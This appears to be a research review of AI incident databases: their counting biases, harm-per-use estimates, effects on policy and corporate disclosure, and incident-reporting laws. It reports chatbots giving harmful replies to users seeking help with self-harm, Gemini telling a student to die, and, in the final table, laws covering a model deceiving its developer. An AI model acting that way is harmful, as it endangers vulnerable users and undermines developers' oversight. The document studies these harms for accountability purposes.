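The MIT team plans to run a larger study and reclassify the whole database with the better model and instructions. Until then, the labels for cause have more support than those for legal risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* puts 3% of incidents in the EU AI Act's prohibited category and 35% in its high-risk category. In the test, 43% of errors on this scale were too high and 57% too low, so many may cancel out in a total, but an error can still mislead someone who looks up a single incident to see whether the law treats the system as high-risk.

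## What can a count of AI incidents show?

The AI Incident Database lists 55% more incidents for 2025 than for 2024. A count like this can rise because people report more of the harm that occurs, because they use AI more, or because each use does more harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) presents such increases as evidence of accelerating harm and a sign that companies are releasing AI faster than anyone can check it. That may be true, but the totals can't establish it.

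The three factors multiply:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that between two years use tripled, harm per use halved, and the share of harms recorded rose by 4%. The count would rise by 56% (3 × 0.5 × 1.04 = 1.56), close to the real increase in harms of 50%, even though each use had become safer. The count would rise by the same amount if use and reporting stayed constant and harm per use rose by 56%.

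### A surge in reports

Reports of child sexual abuse material show how much reporting alone can change a count. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* says they contained no information anyone could act on. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, relays Bloomberg's explanation for the roughly 380,000 that Amazon sent in the first half of the year. Amazon had scanned its models' training data and found known images of real victims, none of them AI-generated.

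Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that NCMEC's reporting form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". A company can tick it for an old photograph in training data or for a new image that a user made with AI. NCMEC counts just over 7,000 reports in 2025 of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material. That is a grave problem, but these reports make up about 0.5% of the total.

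### Six filters between a harm and a database

Most harms never reach a database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through before it is recorded. The table applies them to two kinds of harm, using invented pass rates.

| Filter | Harms it tends to remove | Robotaxi crash with injuries | Unfair refusal of credit |
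|---|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm | Slow or invisible harms | 100% | 10% |
| Someone attributes it to AI | Harms blamed on a person or on bad luck | 95% | 30% |
| A record exists and survives | Harms that leave no documents or logs | 100% | 50% |
| Someone reports it | Harms that companies, victims or governments keep private | 90% | 10% |
| The database picks it up | Harms covered only in small outlets or other languages | 80% | 40% |
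| It fits the database's scope | Patterns with no identifiable event | 100% | 50% |
| **Passes all six** | | **68%** | **0.03%** |

At these rates, 100 crashes would produce 68 entries, and 100,000 unfair refusals would produce 30. Refusals would be a thousand times as common as crashes, but a reader of the database would conclude that crashes were more than twice as common.

The first filter probably removes the most. A rejected borrower sees only the refusal and can't compare it with decisions about other applicants. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. Every incident in its dataset came through a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, and none included a child's own account.

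Whether an incident gets into a database depends partly on luck. Mengesha and colleagues learned from the AI Incident Database's contributors that most of them submit stories they happen to read, though some run searches or set up alerts. A harm reported only in a local newspaper, in a language that no contributor reads, will probably not be recorded.

The filters also change over time. If the pass rate at each of the six rose by 8%, the count would rise by 59% (1.08^6 ≈ 1.59) with no additional harm. That is slightly more than the increase between 2024 and 2025. The pass rate can't rise at a filter that already passes everything, but for most harms it could rise substantially at several stages.

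Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that reporting can also decline, because individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. Publicity about AI increases reporting, but they suspect the loss of coverage has a larger effect. If so, the count understates the growth in harm.

One way to account for unreported harms is to give a range of possible trends. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes a statistical method for this, in which the range widens as the unreported share grows. To take a simple version, suppose the AI Incident Database records between 5% and 10% of harms each year. The 233 incidents for 2024 would then represent 2,330 to 4,660 harms, and the 362 for 2025 would represent 3,620 to 7,240. Harm could have fallen by as much as 22% or more than tripled. If the database recorded between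 80% and 100% of harms, harm would have risen by at least 24%.

### Dividing harm by use

To find out whether a technology is becoming more dangerous, researchers need to divide harm by exposure. This is easiest for self-driving cars, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and the industry publishes mileage estimates.

Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Most caused property damage but no injuries. The researchers estimate that mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so the rate of reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles even though the count nearly doubled.

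The mileage for 2025 is the weak point because the researchers estimated it by scaling up figures from Waymo, the largest operator. Waymo accounted for about 49% of the industry's miles by one measure and 68% of its crash reports, and the researchers used the average of the two as its share of the miles. If its true share was 68%, total mileage was lower than they estimated and the crash rate was about 7.5. That is still an improvement on 2024, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on this choice.

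AI as a whole has no equivalent of mileage. Trout and colleagues built a substitute by combining several measures of use, such as weekly users and business spending on AI models. They compared this with an index of incidents built from entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and safety figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025.

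The lead author works for a company that insures AI, which gives him an interest in showing that the risk is manageable. But the result holds when any single data source is removed, and the paper discloses its weaknesses. It has only three years of data, and its incident index adds deaths alleged in lawsuits to accounts that Anthropic banned, though some of those accounts may have harmed nobody.

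The size of the improvement also depends on which incident count researchers use and what they divide it by. Entries in the AI Incident Database fell by 91% relative to business spending on AI models between 2023 and 2025. When Trout and colleagues compared OpenAI's content moderation figures with the number of ChatGPT messages, the ratio fell by only about 12% between 2024 and 2025. These comparisons cover different periods and kinds of incident, but the second at least uses figures for the same product. OpenAI's moderation figures are also biased, because a company that looks harder for violations will find more.

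### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure for one of the most serious questions about chatbots. They asked how many conversations a year between US users and chatbots involve someone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. No company publishes that number, so they estimated it in three steps:

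1. They estimated the number of users. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. Using the share of those users who live in the United States (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, they calculated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million to 243 million.
2. They estimated how many of those users were at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to every chatbot in both years.
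3. They estimated how often the chatbot responded badly. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they assumed that 60% of replies were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

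The researchers call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. The label can sound too reassuring, since the estimated number of harmful conversations still rose by two thirds.

### How much rests on OpenAI's figures

The biggest assumption is that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which had only about 60% of users by late 2025. If the others had not improved, the harmful share would have fallen by about 16 points instead of 27, to roughly 44% in 2025. The number of harmful conversations would then have more than doubled, to about 5.3 million. Companion apps such as Character.AI are a particular concern because they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

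The test results are also a poor guide to ordinary conversations. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to make its models fail, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The study nevertheless applied them to all conversations about self-harm, so 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. OpenAI's standard was also broader than the study's question, because a response could fall short of the company's desired behaviour without encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

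Several smaller assumptions matter too:

- OpenAI published the 0.15% rate in October 2025, but the study uses it from January 2024 onwards.
- Each at-risk user counts as one conversation a week, although some have several and others continue the same one for weeks.
- The total of 243 million weekly users is implausibly close to the 249 million American adults who use the internet, a figure from elsewhere in the same paper. Adding up the users of different chatbots probably counts many people more than once.

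An error in the number of users affects both rows of millions by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the harmful share. That share depends only on the three percentages from OpenAI's tests and how many conversations fell in each period. The 60% for 2024 is the study's starting assumption. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's own, which the study extends to OpenAI's competitors.

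OpenAI has other evidence that ChatGPT improved. It estimates that its recent safeguards cut inadequate responses about self-harm and suicide by 65%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports smaller gains on two other sets of difficult prompts, where the October 2025 update reduced failures from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%. All of these results suggest improvement, but they all come from OpenAI's evaluations of its own product.

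### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues judged that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The estimate of 2.4 million, for example, becomes a range from 1.2 million to 4.8 million, which should contain the true value 95% of the time.

A computer then draws random values from these ranges thousands of times and checks which way each trend goes. The paper's formulas imply that the harmful share falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14%, and barely changes in the rest. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82% to measure how firmly the evidence points in one direction. It divides the resulting 68% between the two outcomes in proportion and labels the remainder unclassifiable. The final weights are:

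- mitigating: 58.6%
- unclassifiable: 31.6%
- escalating (exposure and harm per exposure both rising): 9.8%

These weights are cautious, but they depend on margins that the researchers chose by judgement. If the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of three, which seems possible given how OpenAI selected its test conversations, the same formulas would give about 39% for mitigating and 49% for unclassifiable. The study can support little more than a conclusion of "probably improving", based on one company's evidence.

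### What the databases found on the same question

The researchers also searched two incident databases for cases that matched their question. They used a language model to find matches, then read the results themselves.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
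| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimate of harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The researchers found only three cases among the OECD's 77 entries after removing duplicates and general articles about chatbots and suicide. A chart of the raw entries would have shown almost a tenfold increase.

Of the AI Incident Database's 12 entries, six described individual people, three described safety tests of chatbots, and three were broader accounts, such as a warning from psychologists. The language model also estimated how many people or conversations each entry represented. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the broader accounts. One of them concerned OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

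After this cleaning, the individual cases give a lower bound on the true number of incidents. Even that bound is uncertain, because many entries rest on allegations that no court has tested. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) says that the AI Incident Database's reliance on media reports probably makes its totals too low.

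A lower bound is weak evidence of a trend. When the number of recorded cases goes from one to three, the total may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The databases and the estimate also cover different events. Most of the individual cases involved a death or physical injury, while nearly all of the estimated four million conversations would have left no public trace.

For some harms, incident counts can't show even a rough trend. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify wrongful arrests caused by face recognition and found six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024. They declined to say whether the technology was becoming safer, because nobody keeps a full count of how often state and local police search for faces. They drew no conclusion about deepfake investment scams either, because scammers don't disclose how many people they approach and people rarely report failed attempts.

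### Borrowing from public health

Health agencies often have to act on incomplete case counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic they sorted outbreaks into phases such as acceleration and decline, and matched their measures to the phase. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt this idea to AI with six phases:

1. no evidence that the harm has occurred
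2. rare
3. expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. endemic (persistently common), without effective controls
5. endemic, but contained by controls
6. rare, because controls work

A regulator might only keep watch on a rare harm but investigate one that is expanding rapidly.

The researchers compared the AI Incident Database with California's records of self-driving car collisions to test whether incident data can identify the phase. Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report every collision within ten days. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never had more than four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

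The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, so one explained about 1.5% of the variation in the other. The researchers then used each source to assign every month a phase, based on the level of incidents and whether it was rising. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.062, barely above zero.

The comparison was somewhat unfair because the database included crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas that a human driver was supervising, which California's records of test vehicles would not cover. Even so, agreement this poor is a strong reason not to read a phase directly from a chart of news-based incidents.

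Abraham and colleagues conclude that human experts should decide the phase, using the incident reports as one source among several. To show how this might work, they read the reports on self-driving cars themselves and traced Waymo's arrival in California, the entry of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The approach is plausible, but this is a weak test of it because the same researchers had already analysed the official collision data. A better test would give the reports to experts who had not seen those data.

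Their second case, deepfakes, shows how much judgement it can take to assign a phase. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers measured exposure by the number of developers who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for this and for public interest in the subject, they found that incidents had moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. Under their full set of rules, that period was endemic but contained. The researchers chose "endemic and unmitigated" instead, because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the underlying risk. The two labels call for different policies, and the incident count was not enough to choose between them.

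Careless claims about trends can spread quickly. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". According to Abraham and colleagues, The Guardian ran a headline four days later saying that a study had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

### When to use a count, and when to ask something else

Incident databases are much better at showing that a harm exists than at showing how common it is. One well-documented case is enough to refute a company's claim that its product could not cause a particular injury. But finding no similar incident in the database does not mean that a company's own system is safe, as Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) warn companies in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*.

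Individual cases also contain details that a rate leaves out. In several of the suicides linked to chatbots, the person had exchanged thousands of messages with the system. A tester who knows this will try long conversations as well as single questions. Databases can also reveal new kinds of harm that no survey yet covers.

Surveys measure common or private harms better than incident counts do. Non-consensual sexual deepfakes are now widespread enough for researchers to ask a random sample of people whether they have been victims. Surveys can also show how much a count misses. US surveys from 2005 to 2017 found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to the government or a consumer body. Mengesha and colleagues used this rate to estimate that the FBI's 62,000 complaints in 2025 about cryptocurrency investment scams, which often involve AI-generated media, represent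 about 1.24 million victims. The estimate is rough because the surveys are old and victims of these scams may complain more or less often than the fraud victims surveyed.

A survey can also contradict the impression that a rising count gives. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses saying they had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's total rose by 55%. But among the businesses that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers incidents that companies noticed in their own operations and were willing to admit, so it would miss most harm to the public.

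Company data are essential for working out how often a product fails in use, but they can mislead if the company changes how it measures failures. OpenAI cautions that its future figures on suicide and self-harm may not be comparable with those from 2025. Readers could still follow the trend if OpenAI used both the old and new methods for a few months and published both sets of results.

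## Do incident databases change what governments and companies do?

Researchers, journalists and officials use incident databases. There is some evidence that the databases have influenced decisions, mostly about how to record incidents. No study has shown that they have reduced harm.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) lists The Guardian's report of deepfake fraud on an "industrial scale" among the achievements of the AI Incident Database, which he founded. The report shows that the database's work reaches newspapers, but not that anyone acted on it.

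### The OECD's reporting form

The best-documented influence is on the OECD, which in 2025 published a common set of fields for reporting AI incidents so that countries could compare and share what they collect. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) name the AI Incident Database as one of the four sources they used to draw up 88 possible fields, such as the date of the event and the severity of the harm. They cut the list to 29 fields, seven of which are mandatory. McGregor is among the experts they thank.

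The database probably influenced the final list less than being one of four sources would suggest, because the other three all belonged to the OECD: a scheme for classifying AI systems, a portal of product recalls, and its own incidents monitor. A field normally made the list by appearing in at least three of the four sources. A field in all three OECD sources could therefore qualify without the database, while a field found only in the database had to add an essential detail that the recurring fields lacked.

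The OECD then asked two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, to turn its fields into a standard. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 fields and a target date of October 2027. The standard will not cover who must report an incident, when, or to whom. McGregor also credits the OECD's work with starting the European process that produced ETSI's technical specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026).

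Common fields would make records easier to combine. Garris, who edits the draft, has also compared it with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, so the law may one day require companies to fill in these fields. But a standard form doesn't by itself make anyone report incidents. The database has helped to shape how governments might describe AI harm, but that falls short of changing what they do about it.

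### Bills for a US federal database

Americans have been proposing a federal database of AI incidents for years. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) suggested a voluntary national hub, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists several research and policy groups in favour. One, the Future Society, wanted mandatory reports for the most serious events, such as deaths, and voluntary reports for near misses.

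In June 2026 Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (House Science Committee, 2026), which Ross offered in committee, would have NIST set up a voluntary national database of AI "flaws" or adapt an existing one. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone is hurt.

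The bill commits NIST to much less on incidents. NIST would convene people to consider a voluntary process for tracking them and assess whether it would be useful and worth the cost. A tester could report that a hospital's software underrates certain patients, but an injury to one of those patients would count as an incident, and NIST would only study whether to track those. It would have three years to report back to Congress.

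The AI Incident Database's influence is hard to find in any of this. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, instead presents the National Vulnerability Database, in which NIST catalogues security holes in software, as a model. The word "flaw" also appears in Longpre and Appel (2025), *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, but the announcement doesn't mention their proposal either. Incident counts may have helped to create the demand. Bloomberg Government's article supports its account of the campaign by citing a rise of almost 50% in the OECD monitor's count between April and October 2025.

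The science committee also passed an earlier bill from Ross, with "Incident" in its title where the new one has "Flaw", according to Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Passed Out of House Science Committee*. That bill never became law. House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists H.R. 9333 among ten AI bills that the committee passed together. As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. H.R. 9333 will lapse if it isn't law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

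Congress could also mandate national rules on audits and incident reporting for developers of the most advanced models by passing the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

### What companies tell their investors

If incident records changed how companies think about risk, their own risk disclosures might show it. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can face liability for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues compared these disclosures with AI incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

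The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model sorted both the incidents and the warnings in the filings into MIT's 24 narrower risk types. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages, its labels agreed closely with a human's. For the 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether those filings mentioned that type of risk.

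| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, show how incidents are matched to company filings. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings covered both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of risk that neither filing covered.

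The pattern extends well beyond Alphabet. Filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because a company pays for its system failures, while harm spread over the whole public rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. This is a sensible inference, but they couldn't observe the costs.

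The second row of the table is the study's closest measure of whether companies reacted to incidents. Of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type the company had not already disclosed, only 9% were followed by a disclosure in the next round of filings. Even that may be coincidence, because nearly two thirds of these incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding AI risks of many kinds to their filings. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and the researchers link this to a general shift after ChatGPT's release.

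Specific reactions were even rarer. In 56 cases, about 3% of the total, the company either reported the incident itself or rewrote an existing warning to reflect it.

The study can't isolate the effect of a database, because every incident in it came from one. Doing so would require comparing them with similar incidents that no database had recorded. Company lawyers would also have known about most of these events from newspapers anyway. The sample leaves out companies that weren't filing with the US regulator, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

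The 50% figure also depends on how closely a filing must match the incident. The undisclosed share would drop to 26% if any mention of any AI harm counted, and would rise if a filing had to describe something like the actual event. A missing disclosure isn't necessarily illegal, since one bad chatbot answer may not matter to an investor in a company of Alphabet's size. A company may also respond to an incident without disclosing it. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot after an incident, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

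### 480 incidents and three sets of rules

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* searched reports in the AI Incident Database for keywords that might indicate that companies had complied with the EU AI Act, NIST's voluntary risk framework or the GDPR. An initial screening found 1,123 relevant incidents from 2020 to 2026. After removing scams, deliberate misuse and other poor fits, the researchers analysed 480.

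The paper's most striking result is that 77.1% of incidents showed no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the AI Act requires. The paper calls this "non-compliance", but the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not apply to anyone when the study came out in May 2026, and many of the systems were outside Europe. News stories about faulty products also seldom describe the maker's monitoring programme, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that none existed. For the GDPR, the researchers found too little evidence to judge 92% of the relevant incidents.

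The paper puts more weight on a comparison between incidents that companies detected and those that outsiders did. Outsiders found 456 of the 480 incidents and companies found 24. Of the 24 that companies found, 21 (87.5%) were at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with about 24 (5.3%) of those that outsiders found. The paper calls internal monitoring potentially the most useful intervention available.

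That conclusion is much too strong. The researchers judged whether a company had monitored its system partly by how the incident came to light. An incident that the company's own monitoring detected would therefore tend to count as evidence of monitoring, so the method itself creates much of the gap. The paper does acknowledge two other problems: the internal group is tiny, and companies that catch a fault early may fix it before it is reported to any database.

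Reports on 57.5% of the incidents contained signs that someone had recalled, suspended or withdrawn the system, usually after outside pressure. This less prominent figure is more relevant to whether publicity changes conduct, but keywords can mislead here too, since a story may mention a shutdown that critics only demanded. We also can't credit the database with a withdrawal that was already in the news when an editor created the record. The eating disorder association, for example, took its chatbot offline because of an Instagram post.

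### Why companies and governments don't share

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, expecting companies and governments to build their own collections and share them. In June 2026 he wrote that this "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

McGregor blames the law for much of the companies' reluctance. A claimant generally has to prove harm to win damages, and an incident record documents that harm. A court can order a company to hand over its internal records, so an honest analysis of what went wrong could become the claimant's best evidence. He points to a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending.

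Governments have collected reports of software security holes for decades, and companies broadly accept this because everyone benefits from closing the holes. Collecting records of harm is politically harder because it exposes powerful companies to lawsuits, which gives them reason to resist. McGregor notes that the US consumer product regulator's power to publish data on hazards is still contested. He advises governments to start with AI security incidents and broaden later, and he welcomes H.R. 9333, which roughly follows that path.

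Governments risk never reaching the later stage. A security database would suit incidents such as a stolen model or a hijacked chatbot, but it would be poorly suited to recording a welfare algorithm that works as designed and still treats people unfairly. Outside monitors have been best at exposing that kind of harm.

Opinions differ on whether reporting invites lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that it should reduce the legal risk, because a company that took part in shared monitoring and acted on what it learned could show a court that it had behaved reasonably. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought that reports could lead to litigation and that a broad mandate would produce a lot of useless information. Both could be right about different companies, because a record of a problem helps a company that fixed it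 but is evidence against one that knew and did nothing.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to the company's liability. This might well make products safer, but it would also keep the evidence from the people the product had already hurt, and outsiders couldn't check whether the engineers had met the requirements.

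### Does blame work better?

McGregor wants AI to have a "blameless" safety culture, in which people report failures because they trust that others will use the reports to prevent a repeat. But the evidence from audits suggests that companies change when they are publicly blamed. Face analysis companies improved their systems after Gender Shades named them, and Facebook changed its housing advertisements after years of bad publicity and lawsuits.

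The best measurement of the effect of public disclosure, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, comes from mining. A 2010 law required listed companies in the United States to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the government already published the same records online. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports, and found that the rule cut injuries by about 13%.

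The mining evidence is encouraging for disclosure in general but less so for incident databases. The records were already public, yet injuries fell further once investors saw those records in a company's own report. A public database may therefore do much less than a disclosure that a company has to make, under its own name, to investors whose opinion affects its share price. Government inspectors also established the facts in mining, whereas an AI incident record may rest on a single news story.

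Aviation uses both confidentiality and blame, for different purposes. Confidentiality helps uncover near misses, because an engineer who has seen one is often the only person who knows about it and won't report it if the result is a lawsuit. Once an injury is public, nobody needs to be persuaded to disclose it, and blame becomes more useful as a way to apply pressure.

### What aviation, medicines and vehicles have that AI lacks

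Supporters of AI incident reporting often point to other industries. In the United States, the arrangements look roughly like this:

| | Aviation | Medicines | Automated vehicles | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Aircraft operators, for accidents and certain serious incidents | Manufacturers; doctors and patients may | Manufacturers and operators, for crashes | Nobody |
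| Who investigates | National Transportation Safety Board | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and manufacturers | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Editors check published sources |
| Who can force a change | Federal Aviation Administration | FDA | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Nobody |
| Known effect of the reports | Many warnings, but no good estimate of accidents prevented | Main evidence for most drug withdrawals | Investigations and penalties, but no estimate of crashes prevented | Influence on forms and research |

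The United States set up its confidential system for reporting aviation incidents after a crash that better information sharing might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their instructions and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the TWA crew.

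The aviation regulator invited pilots to report mistakes, but many didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's staff remove names and identifying details and send warnings to people who can fix the hazard. A pilot who reports an accidental rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the safety board investigates accidents in public.

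Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of how much the confidential reports contributed. US aviation law partly addresses McGregor's worry about lawsuits. It bars courts from using the safety board's accident reports in claims for damages, but claimants can still use the underlying facts. Congress could protect AI investigations in the same way and still let the people harmed find out what happened.

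Drug side effects are the closest parallel to AI harms, because the maker can't see most of them and the person affected may not suspect the product. Drug companies must report serious, unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them. But Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that the typical reporting system missed about 94% of side effects.

Even so, these reports have had large consequences. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues studied 462 medicines withdrawn in at least one country between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects, and found that the evidence in 72% of cases consisted of individual reports. It typically took about six years from the first report to the first withdrawal. So a collection that misses nearly all cases can still lead to the removal of dangerous products, provided that somebody follows up the warning signs and has the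 power to act. Withdrawals aren't a measure of better health, though, because patients lose out if a regulator removes a useful drug on weak evidence.

This parallel should reassure the editors of AI databases about their incomplete records, but they lack the FDA's powers to follow up on reports. The FDA can compare reports with prescription figures, ask the manufacturer for its data and require further studies, while an editor at the AI Incident Database can ask a company for its logs but cannot compel it to provide them. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, argue that the lack of a legal mandate has limited adoption of the AI databases and left incidents underrepresented.

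Giving AI reports some legal force might not require a new regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting adverse events and points out that existing agencies may already have authority over some of the risks it uncovers. A report about a biased hiring tool, for example, could go to an employment regulator.

A legal duty to report incidents allows regulators to penalize companies for incomplete reports. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company's initial reports left out the dragging, and the regulator later fined Cruise $1.5 million. Companies face no such penalty for giving a volunteer database an incomplete account, or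 none.

The reported crash rate for self-driving cars appears to have fallen between 2024 and 2025, but nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the duty to report crashes. The cars' software was improving at the same time, and the duty applied across the industry, so there is no obvious comparison group.

AI incident databases could produce better evidence of their own effect than these older systems have. The AI Incident Database already notifies subscribers of new incidents. Its editors could recruit companies that are about to release similar products and send a randomly chosen half of them the records of relevant past failures. Independent testers could then check every company's product for the same faults.

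## What do mandatory incident reports leave for outsiders to find?

Reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary, but a growing number of laws require AI companies to report incidents to governments. In July 2025, only China and the EU required this for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect in January 2027.

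### Four reporting duties compared

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| To whom | The authority in the country where the incident happened | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
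| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident, which the Commission reads as including serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most severe or widespread cases | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
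| Near misses | No | Unclear | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | As in California |
| Can the public report? | Anyone can complain under Article 85 | No right to complain, though anyone can send evidence | Yes | Probably, since the law follows California's closely |
| What the government publishes | No individual reports as a matter of routine | No individual reports as a matter of routine | Anonymised annual totals | An annual report |
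| Start | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

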